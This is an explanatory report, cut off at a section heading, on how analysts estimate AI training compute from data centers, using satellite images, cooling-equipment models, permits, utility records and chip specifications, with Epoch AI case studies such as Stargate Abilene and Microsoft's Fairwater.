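# How uncertainty builds up when AI capability is inferred from data centers

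## The chain of inference from a building to an AI model's abilities

Estimating AI capability from data centers means judging what a developer's AI models can do from the buildings, cooling equipment, power supply and chips behind them. Satellite images can show much of this infrastructure but not the models themselves, and developers often do not report how much computation went into training them. An analyst who starts from a satellite image therefore has to make a series of estimates, each based on the one before, and errors build up.

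### Data centers and the models they produce

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes databases on AI models and hardware, counts buildings as one data center if they are close together (less than 10 km apart, as a rule of thumb), share a hardware owner or facility operator, and run hardware specialized for AI. That hardware includes GPUs, which carry out many simple calculations at once, and custom chips such as Google's TPUs.

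The chips sit close together in tall cabinets, called racks, so that they can exchange data quickly. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes an Nvidia rack, a little over two meters tall, that holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts. Racks in other data centers commonly draw about a tenth of that. The electricity becomes heat, and the machinery that expels so much heat has to be outdoors, which is why outsiders can find these data centers.

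The systems are mostly large language models, programs with billions of adjustable numbers that produce text and computer code. Developers make them in stages. In pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text. At each point it assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or part of a word), and the training software then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that the many other techniques of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that pretraining produces.

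Later, in reinforcement learning, the developer sets the model tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, and adjusts it toward whatever earned a reward, such as a correct answer or a program that passes its tests. Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets the model access that knowledge, and the harness, the software around the finished model, lets the model apply it.

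All of this runs on the same kinds of chips, as do the experiments that never lead to a product and the daily work of answering customers.

### Why outsiders want to know

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) names the public, researchers, policymakers and investors as users of its estimates. For example, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the power of Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 170 megawatts, based on satellite images, a model of its cooling equipment, company disclosures and what is known about Chinese chips. Its computing capacity is about 7% of that of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. These figures describe hardware, but a government watching a rival would rather know whether a model trained at Horinger could match the leading ones, and inferring that takes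 several more steps.

Agreements on advanced AI could set a compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes this as a quantity of computation above which a violation becomes possible. The threshold may be a total amount of computation or a speed, and treaty inspectors must monitor every combination of chips that could exceed it. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), relies partly on satellites, aircraft and electricity data to catch major discrepancies between the infrastructure a country declares and what it has built.

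In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are more guarded about what can be learned from a distance. They see "a large leap from locating a data center to determining how it is used", and they treat satellite images and open sources as supplements to stronger methods: security features inside the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. They also point out that confirming a run stayed under a given number of operations does not show whether that number was the right limit. There is also a dispute over whether rivals who can watch each other's data centers would deter each other.

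### The formula

From electricity to computation, the chain is arithmetic:

> Training compute = (IT power ÷ power per chip with its overheads) × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of chips given to the run × utilization × seconds of training

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of such operations per second. Training compute is the total FLOP that a developer spends on the training run that produces a given model. The other terms are these:

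- IT power is the electrical power that reaches the computing equipment, without cooling and other building loads. A whole facility typically needs about 1.3 times as much; the ratio of the two has the name power usage effectiveness, or PUE.
- Power per chip with its overheads is the rated draw of one chip (700 watts for Nvidia's H100) plus its portion of everything else in the computer halls, such as memory, ordinary processors and networking.
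- Peak FLOP/s is the top speed on the manufacturer's data sheet.
- The share of chips is the fraction of the site that works on the one run of interest, as opposed to other runs, experiments, customers or another tenant.
- Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the run achieves in useful computation. It stays below one because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other.
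- Seconds of training is the length of the run.

The formula joins two that Epoch AI uses for different purposes. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database divides IT power by the power per chip to get the number of chips at a site. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* multiplies training time, number of chips, peak speed and utilization to get the compute behind a model. The number of chips at a site and the number of chips in a training run are different quantities, however, and the share is what converts one into the other. (If a run spans several sites, the analyst has to add up the contributions.)

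iGPT-L, a version of OpenAI's image model ImageGPT, illustrates the second half of the chain. OpenAI reported training it for roughly 2,500 V100-days, which could mean 250 of Nvidia's V100 chips running for ten days. Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies 2,500 days by 86,400 seconds per day, a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s and an assumed utilization of 0.3 to get 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Because OpenAI had disclosed the chip type and chip-time, Epoch AI had to assume only the utilization and the number format. An observer with only an estimate of a building's power would have to estimate the chip type and chip-time as well.

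Past this point the chain depends on how well developers use their computation:

> Effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency
>
> Pretraining loss follows from effective compute
>
> Task ability follows from pretraining loss, later training and the way the model is used

Algorithmic efficiency is how much less computation a newer training method needs than an older one to reach the same model quality. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) defines effective compute as the raw computation a developer would have needed to reach the same performance without the newer method. If the newer method needs a quarter of the computation, a training run of 10^25 FLOP that uses it has an effective compute of 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

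The multiplier can vary with the amount of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) writes it as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. If f grows with C, an improvement worth a factor of two in a small experiment could be worth a factor of ten in a very large run, and someone who applied the small experiment's multiplier to the large run would underestimate the improvement.

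Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after pretraining. Only part of a model's total training compute affects this loss, because reinforcement learning also uses compute. Pretraining loss also does not determine a model's abilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differ little in pretraining loss, and concludes that the company's progress in between came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models. If he is right, the effect of later training is far too large to treat as a correction to an estimate based on pretraining loss.

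### The units, with examples

Computing 1.5 × 2.2 + 0.7 takes two floating-point operations (FLOP), one multiplication and one addition. Training xAI's model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A 2024 iPad Pro performs around 38 trillion operations per second, and Epoch AI estimates that it would need about 400,000 years to train Grok 4, assuming the model fit in its memory.

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is one order of magnitude more than 10^25. Half an order of magnitude is a factor of about three, because three times three is close to ten.

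An H100-equivalent, or H100e, is a unit of computing capacity equal to the peak speed of one Nvidia H100 chip, which Epoch AI sets at 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. A thousand chips, each 2.5 times as fast as an H100, equal 2,500 H100e. Horinger has an estimated 81,000 H100e, or about 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second, although Epoch AI believes the chips there are Huawei's Ascend models.

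Multiplying and dividing an estimate by its error factor gives a range that contains the true value with a stated probability. Epoch AI estimates that its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For an estimate of 100 megawatts, that range is 71 to 140 megawatts. Epoch AI's separate database of AI models grades figures as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 31, but those ranges are meant to contain the true value 90% of the time, so a factor of 1.4 from one database is not directly comparable with a factor of 3 from the other.

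Raschka illustrates loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to the fourth. The loss on that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so a probability of 0.25 gives a loss of about 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. The model's loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average over all the tokens in a test text. It depends on the test text and on how the developer splits text into tokens, so scores from different companies are hard to compare. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example in which a model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity.

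A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A model that solves 150 of 200 problems scores 75%, and one that solves 190 scores 95%. That looks like a gain of about a quarter, but the number of failures has dropped from 50 to 10. Such scores can't rise above 100%, however much compute grows.

### Three kinds of error

Some steps in the chain involve ordinary measurement error. For example, an analyst may count the fans on a building's cooling units to estimate how much power the building uses. Even if the count is exact, the estimate may be wrong, because the heat each unit removes depends on how the operator runs it. Better evidence, such as a sharper image or a permit that lists the equipment, reduces errors like this, and analysts can check the method against sites where they already know the power use.

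Other terms are guesses because nobody outside the company knows their values. Epoch AI concedes that even a perfect analysis of a data center sometimes leaves open who uses it and how much of it they use, since rental deals between AI companies and cloud providers are often secret. Its compute estimate for GPT-4 relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of training, and Epoch AI gives it as an example of the lowest of its three grades, which has an error factor of 31. Such a range reflects what an informed person finds plausible. More satellite images will barely narrow it, but a disclosure by the company could remove most of the uncertainty.

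For other links, the rule itself may have changed. Researchers derived the relationships between compute and loss, and between loss and ability, from past models, and these relationships can fail even when their error bars remain narrow. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post for the AI evaluation group METR, describes a possible recent example, using losses that OpenAI had published for 13 of its models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have missed by far more than the scatter around it suggested. The data show loss by date, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against training FLOP. Without that plot, an outsider cannot tell how much of the drop came from using more computation and how much from using it better.

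Koopmanschap and Barten organize their study of treaties around the possibility that the compute required for a dangerous capability will fall over time. A threshold that is safe in one year could be too high a few years later, even if inspectors measure every chip correctly. For each policy, Koopmanschap and Barten look for the threshold at which it stops working.

Independent measurement errors partly cancel when combined, but a rule that fails biases every estimate that uses it in the same direction. A term can have more than one kind of error. Algorithmic efficiency, for example, is a guess because developers keep their methods private, and it is also a rule that may change with the size of the training run.

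## Finding AI data centers and estimating their power

The formula for training compute starts with IT power, but published figures for a data center's power can refer to planned, installed or drawn power. Planned power is what a developer intends to build. Installed power, or capacity, is what the equipment already on the site can support, and drawn power is what the site consumes at a given moment. Epoch AI records capacity and estimates that the sites in its database typically consume 60–80% of it on average, because of idle time and maintenance. For example, a developer might announce 500 megawatts (MW), have 100 MW installed and draw 70 MW on average.

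Most public records bear on only one of these quantities, and confusing them can cause a larger error than miscounting the equipment.

### Finding the sites

Epoch AI starts its search with news reports, company announcements, social media posts, other organizations' databases and its own earlier list of GPU clusters. It first learned of Amazon's Mississippi data centers from The New York Times. When reports name only a city or county, the researchers scan the area in Google Earth and in free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites. In Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large area of newly cleared land, with buildings that matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. They also find some sites by accident, and came across data centers belonging to Microsoft and to Amazon's cloud division, AWS, while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in an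 Ohio business park.

This way of searching favors sites that somebody has already written about. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, an imagery analyst who had contributed to Epoch AI's project argues that ordinary satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because even very large ones can look too generic.

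With a location in hand, the researchers look for equipment that warehouses and factories lack in this combination:

- Cooling units are rectangular machines with fans on top, usually around the building or on its roof.
- Backup generators are smaller boxes in a row along the building, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks.
- A substation, which connects the site to the grid, usually looks like a gray slab covered with metal frames and cables. In China it often sits inside a building of its own, and the same is true of some sites in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates.

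A building of similar size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

### What satellite images measure

Overhead images show installed equipment only if it is outdoors. The Sentinel-2 satellites photograph a site every few days, but at ten meters per pixel, which is enough to show land clearing and new roofs. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires a resolution of 30 centimeters per pixel or finer. Images that sharp cost hundreds to several thousand dollars each, so analysts use few of them. Epoch AI's entry for OpenAI's large data center in Abilene, Texas, uses five high-resolution images, and its entry for Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin uses three.

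A building can look finished from the outside before the computers inside are running. Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, which allows time to fit out the interior and install the racks. If cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, Epoch assumes a later date. It also looks for smaller clues, such as whether neatly parked cars have replaced construction trucks.

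*From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, published by SynMax, a company that sells satellite-based monitoring, describes a 50 MW building in Vineland, New Jersey, with a reported startup date of October 2025. Drone images from March 2026 showed its rooftop cooling fully installed, but SynMax judged from the building's heat that it was not operating. An analyst who counted the cooling units would have overestimated the site's power use by 50 MW. Thermal images could catch more cases like this. The Federation of American Scientists lists thermal imaging as a subject for future research and points to a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 that can resolve heat sources 3.5 meters across.

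Images also go out of date. In early November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 at about 946 MW of IT power. By early December, Epoch AI had raised the figure by almost a third, to 1,246 MW.

### Permits

Data centers in the United States normally need an air-quality permit because their diesel backup generators pollute the air. The permit documents give the number of generators and the capacity of each, and sometimes include blueprints and the number of planned buildings. Developers often buy enough generators to power the whole site at peak demand, in which case the generators' combined capacity is a fair estimate of peak facility power. But some developers buy much less backup capacity, and Epoch AI finds this increasingly common at the largest AI data centers. For those sites, the estimate would be too low.

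Permits show a developer's plans on one date, but the developer may build more or less than planned. Microsoft paused the second phase of Fairwater in January 2025. At xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines in April 2025, although the available permits covered only 15. An estimate of on-site generation based on those permits would have missed more than half of the turbines. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and an image from October showed 12.

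Many American local governments put permits online, but some do not, and rules differ even more between countries. Epoch AI can learn about planned data centers earliest where the paperwork is public, while elsewhere it often has to wait until a building goes up.

### Grid connections and utility records

A data center developer that wants grid power has to request it from a utility, often years in advance. Requests to connect power plants go into public, downloadable queues. *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*, by Cleanview, which sells data on energy projects, reports that no such queue exists for data centers. Local records may also list a project under a holding company's name that an analyst does not recognize, such as Meta's Wildcat LLC.

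Even in a complete list of power requests, the total for a region can be well above what developers will build there. A developer that is still choosing a location can ask several utilities for power for a single data center. It can also apply before it has a customer or financing, which it may never find. Duplicate requests are hard to spot by comparing utilities' lists, because the same project may have a different name in each place.

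Planned capacity at large, well-known projects can easily be counted twice. According to *OpenAI Stargate*, Epoch AI's review of OpenAI's American sites, OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts (GW) but then decided to move the extra capacity to other locations. Microsoft has since taken an adjacent 900-megawatt site. A list that combined the old plan for Abilene with the newer plans would count OpenAI's extra capacity both at Abilene and at the other locations.

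Grid operators' forecasts have the same weakness. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, was planning for 1,480 MW of Microsoft demand in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, in 2026. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* estimates that the data center there has 369 MW of IT power from April 2026, rising to 737 MW in February 2027. Cooling and other overheads would bring the 2026 figure to perhaps 440–520 MW, about a third of what MISO was planning for. Epoch AI acknowledges that its estimates do not entirely fit MISO's number.

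Utilities occasionally disclose how much power a customer receives, which is much better evidence. In May 2025 the Memphis utility announced that xAI was getting 150 MW at Colossus, 142 MW from a new substation and 8 MW from an older one, and had asked for another 150 MW. A third substation, about the same size as the new one, was visible from above. The Federation of American Scientists treats the announcement as broadly confirming that an analyst could have guessed the third substation's capacity from its size. But a utility's figure covers only grid power, so it leaves out electricity from on-site turbines, of which Colossus had many.

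Metered electricity use would be the closest measure of the power a site draws, but it doesn't show what the power is used for. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a steady load of 10 MW could belong to a metal smelter, a paper mill, a chip factory or a large hospital. It could also belong to a cryptocurrency mine. The US government's energy statistics agency has identified 137 of these, with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW.

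### Company statements

Companies sometimes publish a site's power capacity or the number of chips in it, but they may also report progress before it happens. In October 2024 Khazna, an Emirati developer, announced a 100 MW data center in Ajman, with 20 halls of 5 MW each, and said it would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. A press release of April 21, 2025 reported that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the metal framework was only nearing completion in August. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". In the same April update, the company moved completion of the initial phase to December 2026, so an observer who had relied on the first announcement would have counted the site as operating more than a year too soon.

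Joint targets for several sites are even harder to interpret. OpenAI said its sites in Milam County, Texas, and Lordstown, Ohio, could reach a combined 1.5 GW by 2027. In *OpenAI Stargate*, Epoch AI expects no more than about 0.3 GW at Lordstown, where an image from February 2026 showed some cleared land but no large data center under construction.

Companies also define "operational" differently. Some call a site operational when it first draws power, and others when its first group of AI chips comes online.

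### The cooling model

If no company has disclosed a site's power, the cooling equipment is often the best evidence. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted statistical relationships between a unit's cooling capacity (how much heat it can remove, in megawatts) and features that are visible from above: the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space of the unit. Air-cooled chillers and cooling towers have separate relationships. The estimate for a building is then:

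> IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead is slightly more than one. It corrects for heat that comes from power supplies and lighting instead of from the computers.

Epoch AI estimates the whole facility's power by multiplying IT power by the PUE at peak load (peak PUE). Its default is 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. If the evidence is for the whole facility, such as 100 MW at the substation, the estimated IT power would be 83 MW with a peak PUE of 1.2 and 71 MW with 1.4. Companies usually publish annual average PUEs, which tend to be lower than peak PUEs because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Google's average in 2025 was 1.09.

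One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model uses these figures to calculate a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit lists the towers' nominal water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which is about 212 MW of cooling by the industry's standard conversion. Cooling capacity is between IT power and total facility power, so the building's IT power would be between 175 and 210 MW if its peak PUE were 1.2.

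The method cannot guarantee such close agreement. Based on product specifications, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on settings such as fan speed, which can't be seen in photographs. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's calculations for Colossus ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW.

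Epoch AI has not seen errors as large as a factor of two. Its estimates were almost exact in the two cases where it could learn the true cooling capacity. In other cases, it compared the model's results with another reference value, such as the IT power implied by a known number of chips, and the results fell between 77% and 118% of that value.

The model may be less accurate on a new site than that range suggests, because Epoch AI tuned it using the same reference data. The largest error was greater before tuning. In an account of construction speeds, Epoch AI reported discrepancies of up to a factor of 1.5. Some of the reference values are themselves estimates, so a match may only mean that two methods share an assumption.

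Epoch AI gives an error factor of 1.4 for IT power at 80% probability, sensibly allowing for more error than the tuned comparisons showed. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the factor is about 1.5 at 90%, the probability Epoch AI uses in its grades for training compute.

### Stargate Abilene

The Abilene site, which the developer Crusoe is building for Oracle and OpenAI, has eight buildings of similar design, and an unusual amount of evidence about them is public. Epoch AI found six sources for the campus's power, some of them direct reports of capacity and others estimates based on the cooling model or the number of chips. The resulting values range from 139 to 190 MW of total facility power per building. Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent value.

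The chosen figure is close to the bottom of the range. The midpoint is about 165 MW, so Epoch AI's judgment about which sources to trust lowered the estimate by more than a tenth. Epoch AI's database uses a slightly different number. It lists the first two buildings at 288 MW in total, or 144 MW each, which is 103 MW of IT power multiplied by the default peak PUE of 1.4.

In September 2026 an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, totaling 618 MW. That is 103 MW per building, the same figure Crusoe had reported earlier. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* takes "delivered" to mean that the chips are in place and ready to use. The match supports the count of finished buildings but does little to test the cooling model, because Oracle was probably repeating the same design figure.

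For much of the construction period, uncertainty about when buildings began operating mattered more than uncertainty about how much power each one used. Crusoe announced on September 30, 2025 that the first phase, Buildings 1 and 2, was "live", but an image from four days earlier showed trucks and construction equipment around Building 2. Epoch AI counted only Building 1 until December 24. During those three months, the site's estimated IT power was 103 MW counting only Building 1 and 206 MW counting both.

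The latest total, 824 MW, also depends on a guess about when Buildings 7 and 8 started operating, because Oracle gave no date for them. In March 2026, Building 8 looked roughly as Building 3 had the previous September, and Building 3 seems to have taken about seven more months to start operating. Epoch AI therefore assumes that both buildings started around November 1. If neither was operating by then, the true figure is a quarter lower.

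Adding up the site's power supplies, rather than estimating demand from its buildings, would roughly double the estimate. Cleanview lists gas turbines totaling about 1,180 MW, and the site has substations of 200 MW and 1 GW. Together these come to almost 2.4 GW, while the eight buildings need about 1.15 GW including cooling. Cleanview expects the turbines to become backup once the full grid connection is working, so most of the apparent surplus comes from counting two supplies for the same demand.

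### Fairwater and buildings that do not fit the model

Epoch AI first applied its cooling-tower formula to Fairwater and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. It later learned that the equipment was air-cooled condensers. A cooling tower evaporates some of its water, which removes far more heat than blowing air past a closed circuit, so a fan of the same size indicates much less power when the cooling is dry. The two types of equipment are easy to confuse from above. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center* describes 172 fans at Fairwater, each 20 feet (6.1 meters) across, that cool water in a closed loop. The fans on the cooling towers in Omaha are nearly as big.

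Epoch AI now estimates 369 MW of IT power for the first building and no longer lists the cooling model among its evidence for the site. With a peak PUE of 1.2, this would be about 440 MW for the whole facility. Lockwood, writing on a personal website, connects Fairwater with a project that Microsoft reportedly planned at 450 MW. If the new estimate is right, the original one was more than three times too high.

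An error factor of 1.4 does not account for mistakes like this. If errors followed a bell curve with that spread, an estimate would almost never be off by a factor of three, but one wrong label caused an error that large. Epoch AI had reason to doubt the result because it was absurd for a building of that size. A wrong label that only doubled an estimate would be harder to notice.

Forecasts for the site have also changed. Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 GW of total power by late 2027, from four buildings of roughly a gigawatt each, but warned that this projection was more speculative than most. An image from May 2026 showed that Microsoft had regraded part of the land for nine smaller buildings. Epoch AI now projects 11 buildings with 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028, or around 2.7 GW of total power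 at the same PUE.

Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover the standard AWS data center, which has no obvious fans outside and a cooling system that is hard to analyze from above. One of these buildings can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips pack more power into the same space. Until then, an analyst has to estimate the power of these buildings from permits, company statements or chip numbers.

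Power capacity can also be estimated from floor area. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) fills in missing power capacities with a machine-learning model whose inputs include a building's area and the local climate. The paper reports that power capacity and area were highly correlated, and it tests the model on sites held back from training. This approach works for buildings whose cooling equipment isn't visible, but it assumes that new sites use about as much power per square meter as the sites in the training data. That assumption is less reliable for AI data centers because their dense racks use more power per square meter.

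### Computing capacity that surveys miss

Epoch AI's database held 99 sites by early December 2026, with a combined IT power of 15.7 GW. Epoch AI estimates the database's share of the world's AI computing capacity by comparing its estimate of the chips at these sites with a separate estimate of all AI chips sold. On December 3 it put that share at 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The world total would then be about 2.2 times the capacity in the database, and plausibly between 1.3 and 3.3 times.

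Coverage has grown quickly because Epoch AI has added sites to its database. At launch in November 2025, the database had 13 American data centers and about 15% of world capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* put the share at 26% on March 31, 2026, and Epoch AI reported 44% across 86 sites that September. Part of this increase came from adding data centers that already existed, so a chart of the database's total over this period would exaggerate how fast world capacity grew.

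The interval is wide partly because chips are hard to count. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* notes that the sales data are based on financial reports and analysts' estimates. An error in total sales changes the coverage figure even if the database's entry for every site is correct.

Epoch AI deliberately excludes much of the capacity missing from its data. It generally includes a site only if it will have at least roughly 100 MW of IT power when complete, with a lower threshold outside the United States. It also focuses on data centers that started operating in 2024 or later. Older sites and the many smaller ones could together have substantial capacity.

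The published limit of satellite detection is much lower, at about 10 MW, or around 10,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten take this figure from an experiment by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognize data centers in images. The program found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. A plausible reason for a limit in this range is that arrays of cooling towers are economical only above 5 to 10 MW, and smaller sites can use the same kinds of chillers as hospitals and hotels.

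However, four misses are very little evidence for where the limit lies, and none of them was between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW figure comes from a single analysis and that more effort might reveal smaller sites. Searching a country for data centers is also harder than recognizing one in an image, because a search covers so many ordinary buildings that even a low rate of false alarms would produce a long list. The Federation of American Scientists regards automated searches as still mostly conceptual and limits its own guidance to sites of at least 50–100 MW. For a public survey today, 10 MW is better treated as the smallest size that could be found under good conditions than as a limit anyone has achieved worldwide.

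Sales records provide another way to estimate the gap. Epoch AI estimates a total equivalent to 20.2 million H100 chips, of which 15.7 million can be traced to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the other 4.5 million into 1.12 million attributed to China and 3.36 million belonging to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. They conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. These chips may well be in ordinary commercial data centers whose operators do not report their purchases.

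Knowing who owns AI computing capacity does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025. A few months later, researchers could trace more than three quarters of the total to an owner, but Epoch AI's database gave locations for only about a quarter.

### From one site to a country's total

The main source of error in a national total, unlike an estimate for one site, is data centers the analyst hasn't found. Suppose an analyst knows of 50 equally large data centers in a country and has an estimate for each with the usual error factor of 1.4. If the errors are independent, the sum for the 50 sites should be within about 5% of the truth 80% of the time. The real margin would be wider because many of the estimates share cooling formulas and default ratios. But if those sites hold only half of the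 country's capacity, the national total is still too low by a factor of two, and better images of the known sites would not correct that.

The worldwide coverage figure cannot be used to estimate how much capacity the database is missing in a particular country. Dividing the Chinese sites' total by 0.46 would assume that Epoch AI has found the same fraction of China's capacity as of the world's, and nothing in the method supports that. Most of the sites in its database are in the United States, where permits are often public and reporters follow construction closely. Huawei's data center at Horinger has about a fourteenth of the 1.12 million H100-equivalents that the chip records attribute to China, and even a perfect measurement of it would not show where the rest are.

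Analysts can also count chips as they leave the factories. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer this method for monitoring treaties, partly because few companies make the chips and partly because training methods increasingly let many data centers act as one. A chip count includes small sites that satellite surveys would miss. However, it carries over the errors in the sales estimates, and it tracks who owns the chips more easily than where they are. At the planned Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates, Epoch AI lists the Emirati company G42 as the owner and OpenAI as the user, so the same chips could count toward the Emirati or the American total, depending on whether chips are counted by location or by who can use them.

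## From power to chips and peak computing speed

Epoch AI uses two formulas to convert a site's IT power into a number of chips and then into a computing speed:

> Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)
>
> Peak speed = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip

Server overhead is the power of a whole AI server divided by the power of the AI chips in it. IT overhead is the power of all the computing equipment in the building divided by the power of the AI servers. Epoch AI sets IT overhead at 1.14 for every type of chip, after consulting experts and studying the reference design for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips. The two overheads multiply to 1.74 for that rack, so a chip rated at 1,000 watts takes up 1,740 watts of the site's IT power. Epoch AI also uses 1.74 for other companies' servers, so its chip counts for Google, Amazon and Huawei sites are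 based on the overheads of an Nvidia rack.

### 100 megawatts of GB300s

The GB300 NVL72 is the newer version of the same rack. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* lists 1,400 watts per chip and a peak speed of 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers. If the overheads have not changed, the calculation for 100 MW of IT power is:

> 100,000,000 W ÷ (1,400 W × 1.74) ≈ 41,000 chips
>
> 41,000 × 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s ≈ 2.05 × 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 104,000 H100e

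These chips would fill about 570 racks.

SpaceX's stock-market filing, quoted in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, can be used to check the power per chip. It lists a group of 110,000 GB300 chips with 220 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI takes this to mean the power of the servers, which works out to 2 kilowatts per chip, or 2.28 with the IT overhead. At that rate, 100 MW would support about 44,000 chips, 7% more than the formula gives. SemiAnalysis puts the total at 2.12 kilowatts per chip even with a share of the cooling included, so 100 MW would support at least 47,000 chips.

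### Misleading numbers on data sheets

A chip can store a number in 16, 8 or 4 bits. Fewer bits make the number less precise but let the chip perform more operations per second. SemiAnalysis lists the GB300 at 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 16 bits, 5 × 10^15 with 8 and 15 × 10^15 with 4, so the same 100 MW site has a peak speed six times as high with 4 bits as with 16. Epoch AI uses 8-bit floating-point ratings because, as far as it knows, most of the largest training runs use that format. A developer that trained in 16 bits would have half the 8-bit peak speed.

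Mistaking an integer speed for a floating-point speed can also cause a large error. Nvidia's specifications for the GB300 NVL72 give 720 × 10^15 operations per second for the rack on 8-bit floating-point numbers but only 24 × 10^15 on 8-bit integers. Someone who looked for "8-bit" and took the integer figure would underestimate the floating-point speed by a factor of 30.

The figure of 720 × 10^15 is twice too high for ordinary training. Nvidia's chips can skip some calculations when enough of a model's numbers are zero, and ratings "with sparsity" count the skipped operations as if the chip had performed them. Lockwood gives 360 × 10^15 for the rack without sparsity, which is consistent with SemiAnalysis's figure for one chip. Nvidia's page for the DGX GB300, a system with the same 72 chips, also lists 720 × 10^15, but a footnote labels it "without sparsity", which is probably a mistake.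 Halving every Nvidia rating to correct for sparsity would also give wrong results, because the same page lists the 4-bit speed as 1,440 × 10^15 with sparsity and 1,080 × 10^15 without.

Ambiguous chip names can also cause a count to be off by a factor of two. A GB200 is a "superchip" that combines two B200 chips with an ordinary processor, but Epoch AI finds that when people in the industry mention 50,000 GB200s, they usually mean 50,000 B200s. A building's power can help show which is meant. Each building at Abilene has 103 MW of IT power and, by Epoch AI's estimate, room for 50,000 GB200s, which is 2.06 kilowatts for each one. If these were superchips, each B200 would have 1.03 kilowatts. The chip alone is rated at 1 kilowatt, so almost nothing would be left for the rest of the server, which suggests that the 50,000 are single B200s. Names are also inconsistent in the next generation.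 Lockwood notes that Nvidia has used both NVL144 and NVL72 for its Rubin rack, which holds 72 GPUs.

### When nobody has named the chip

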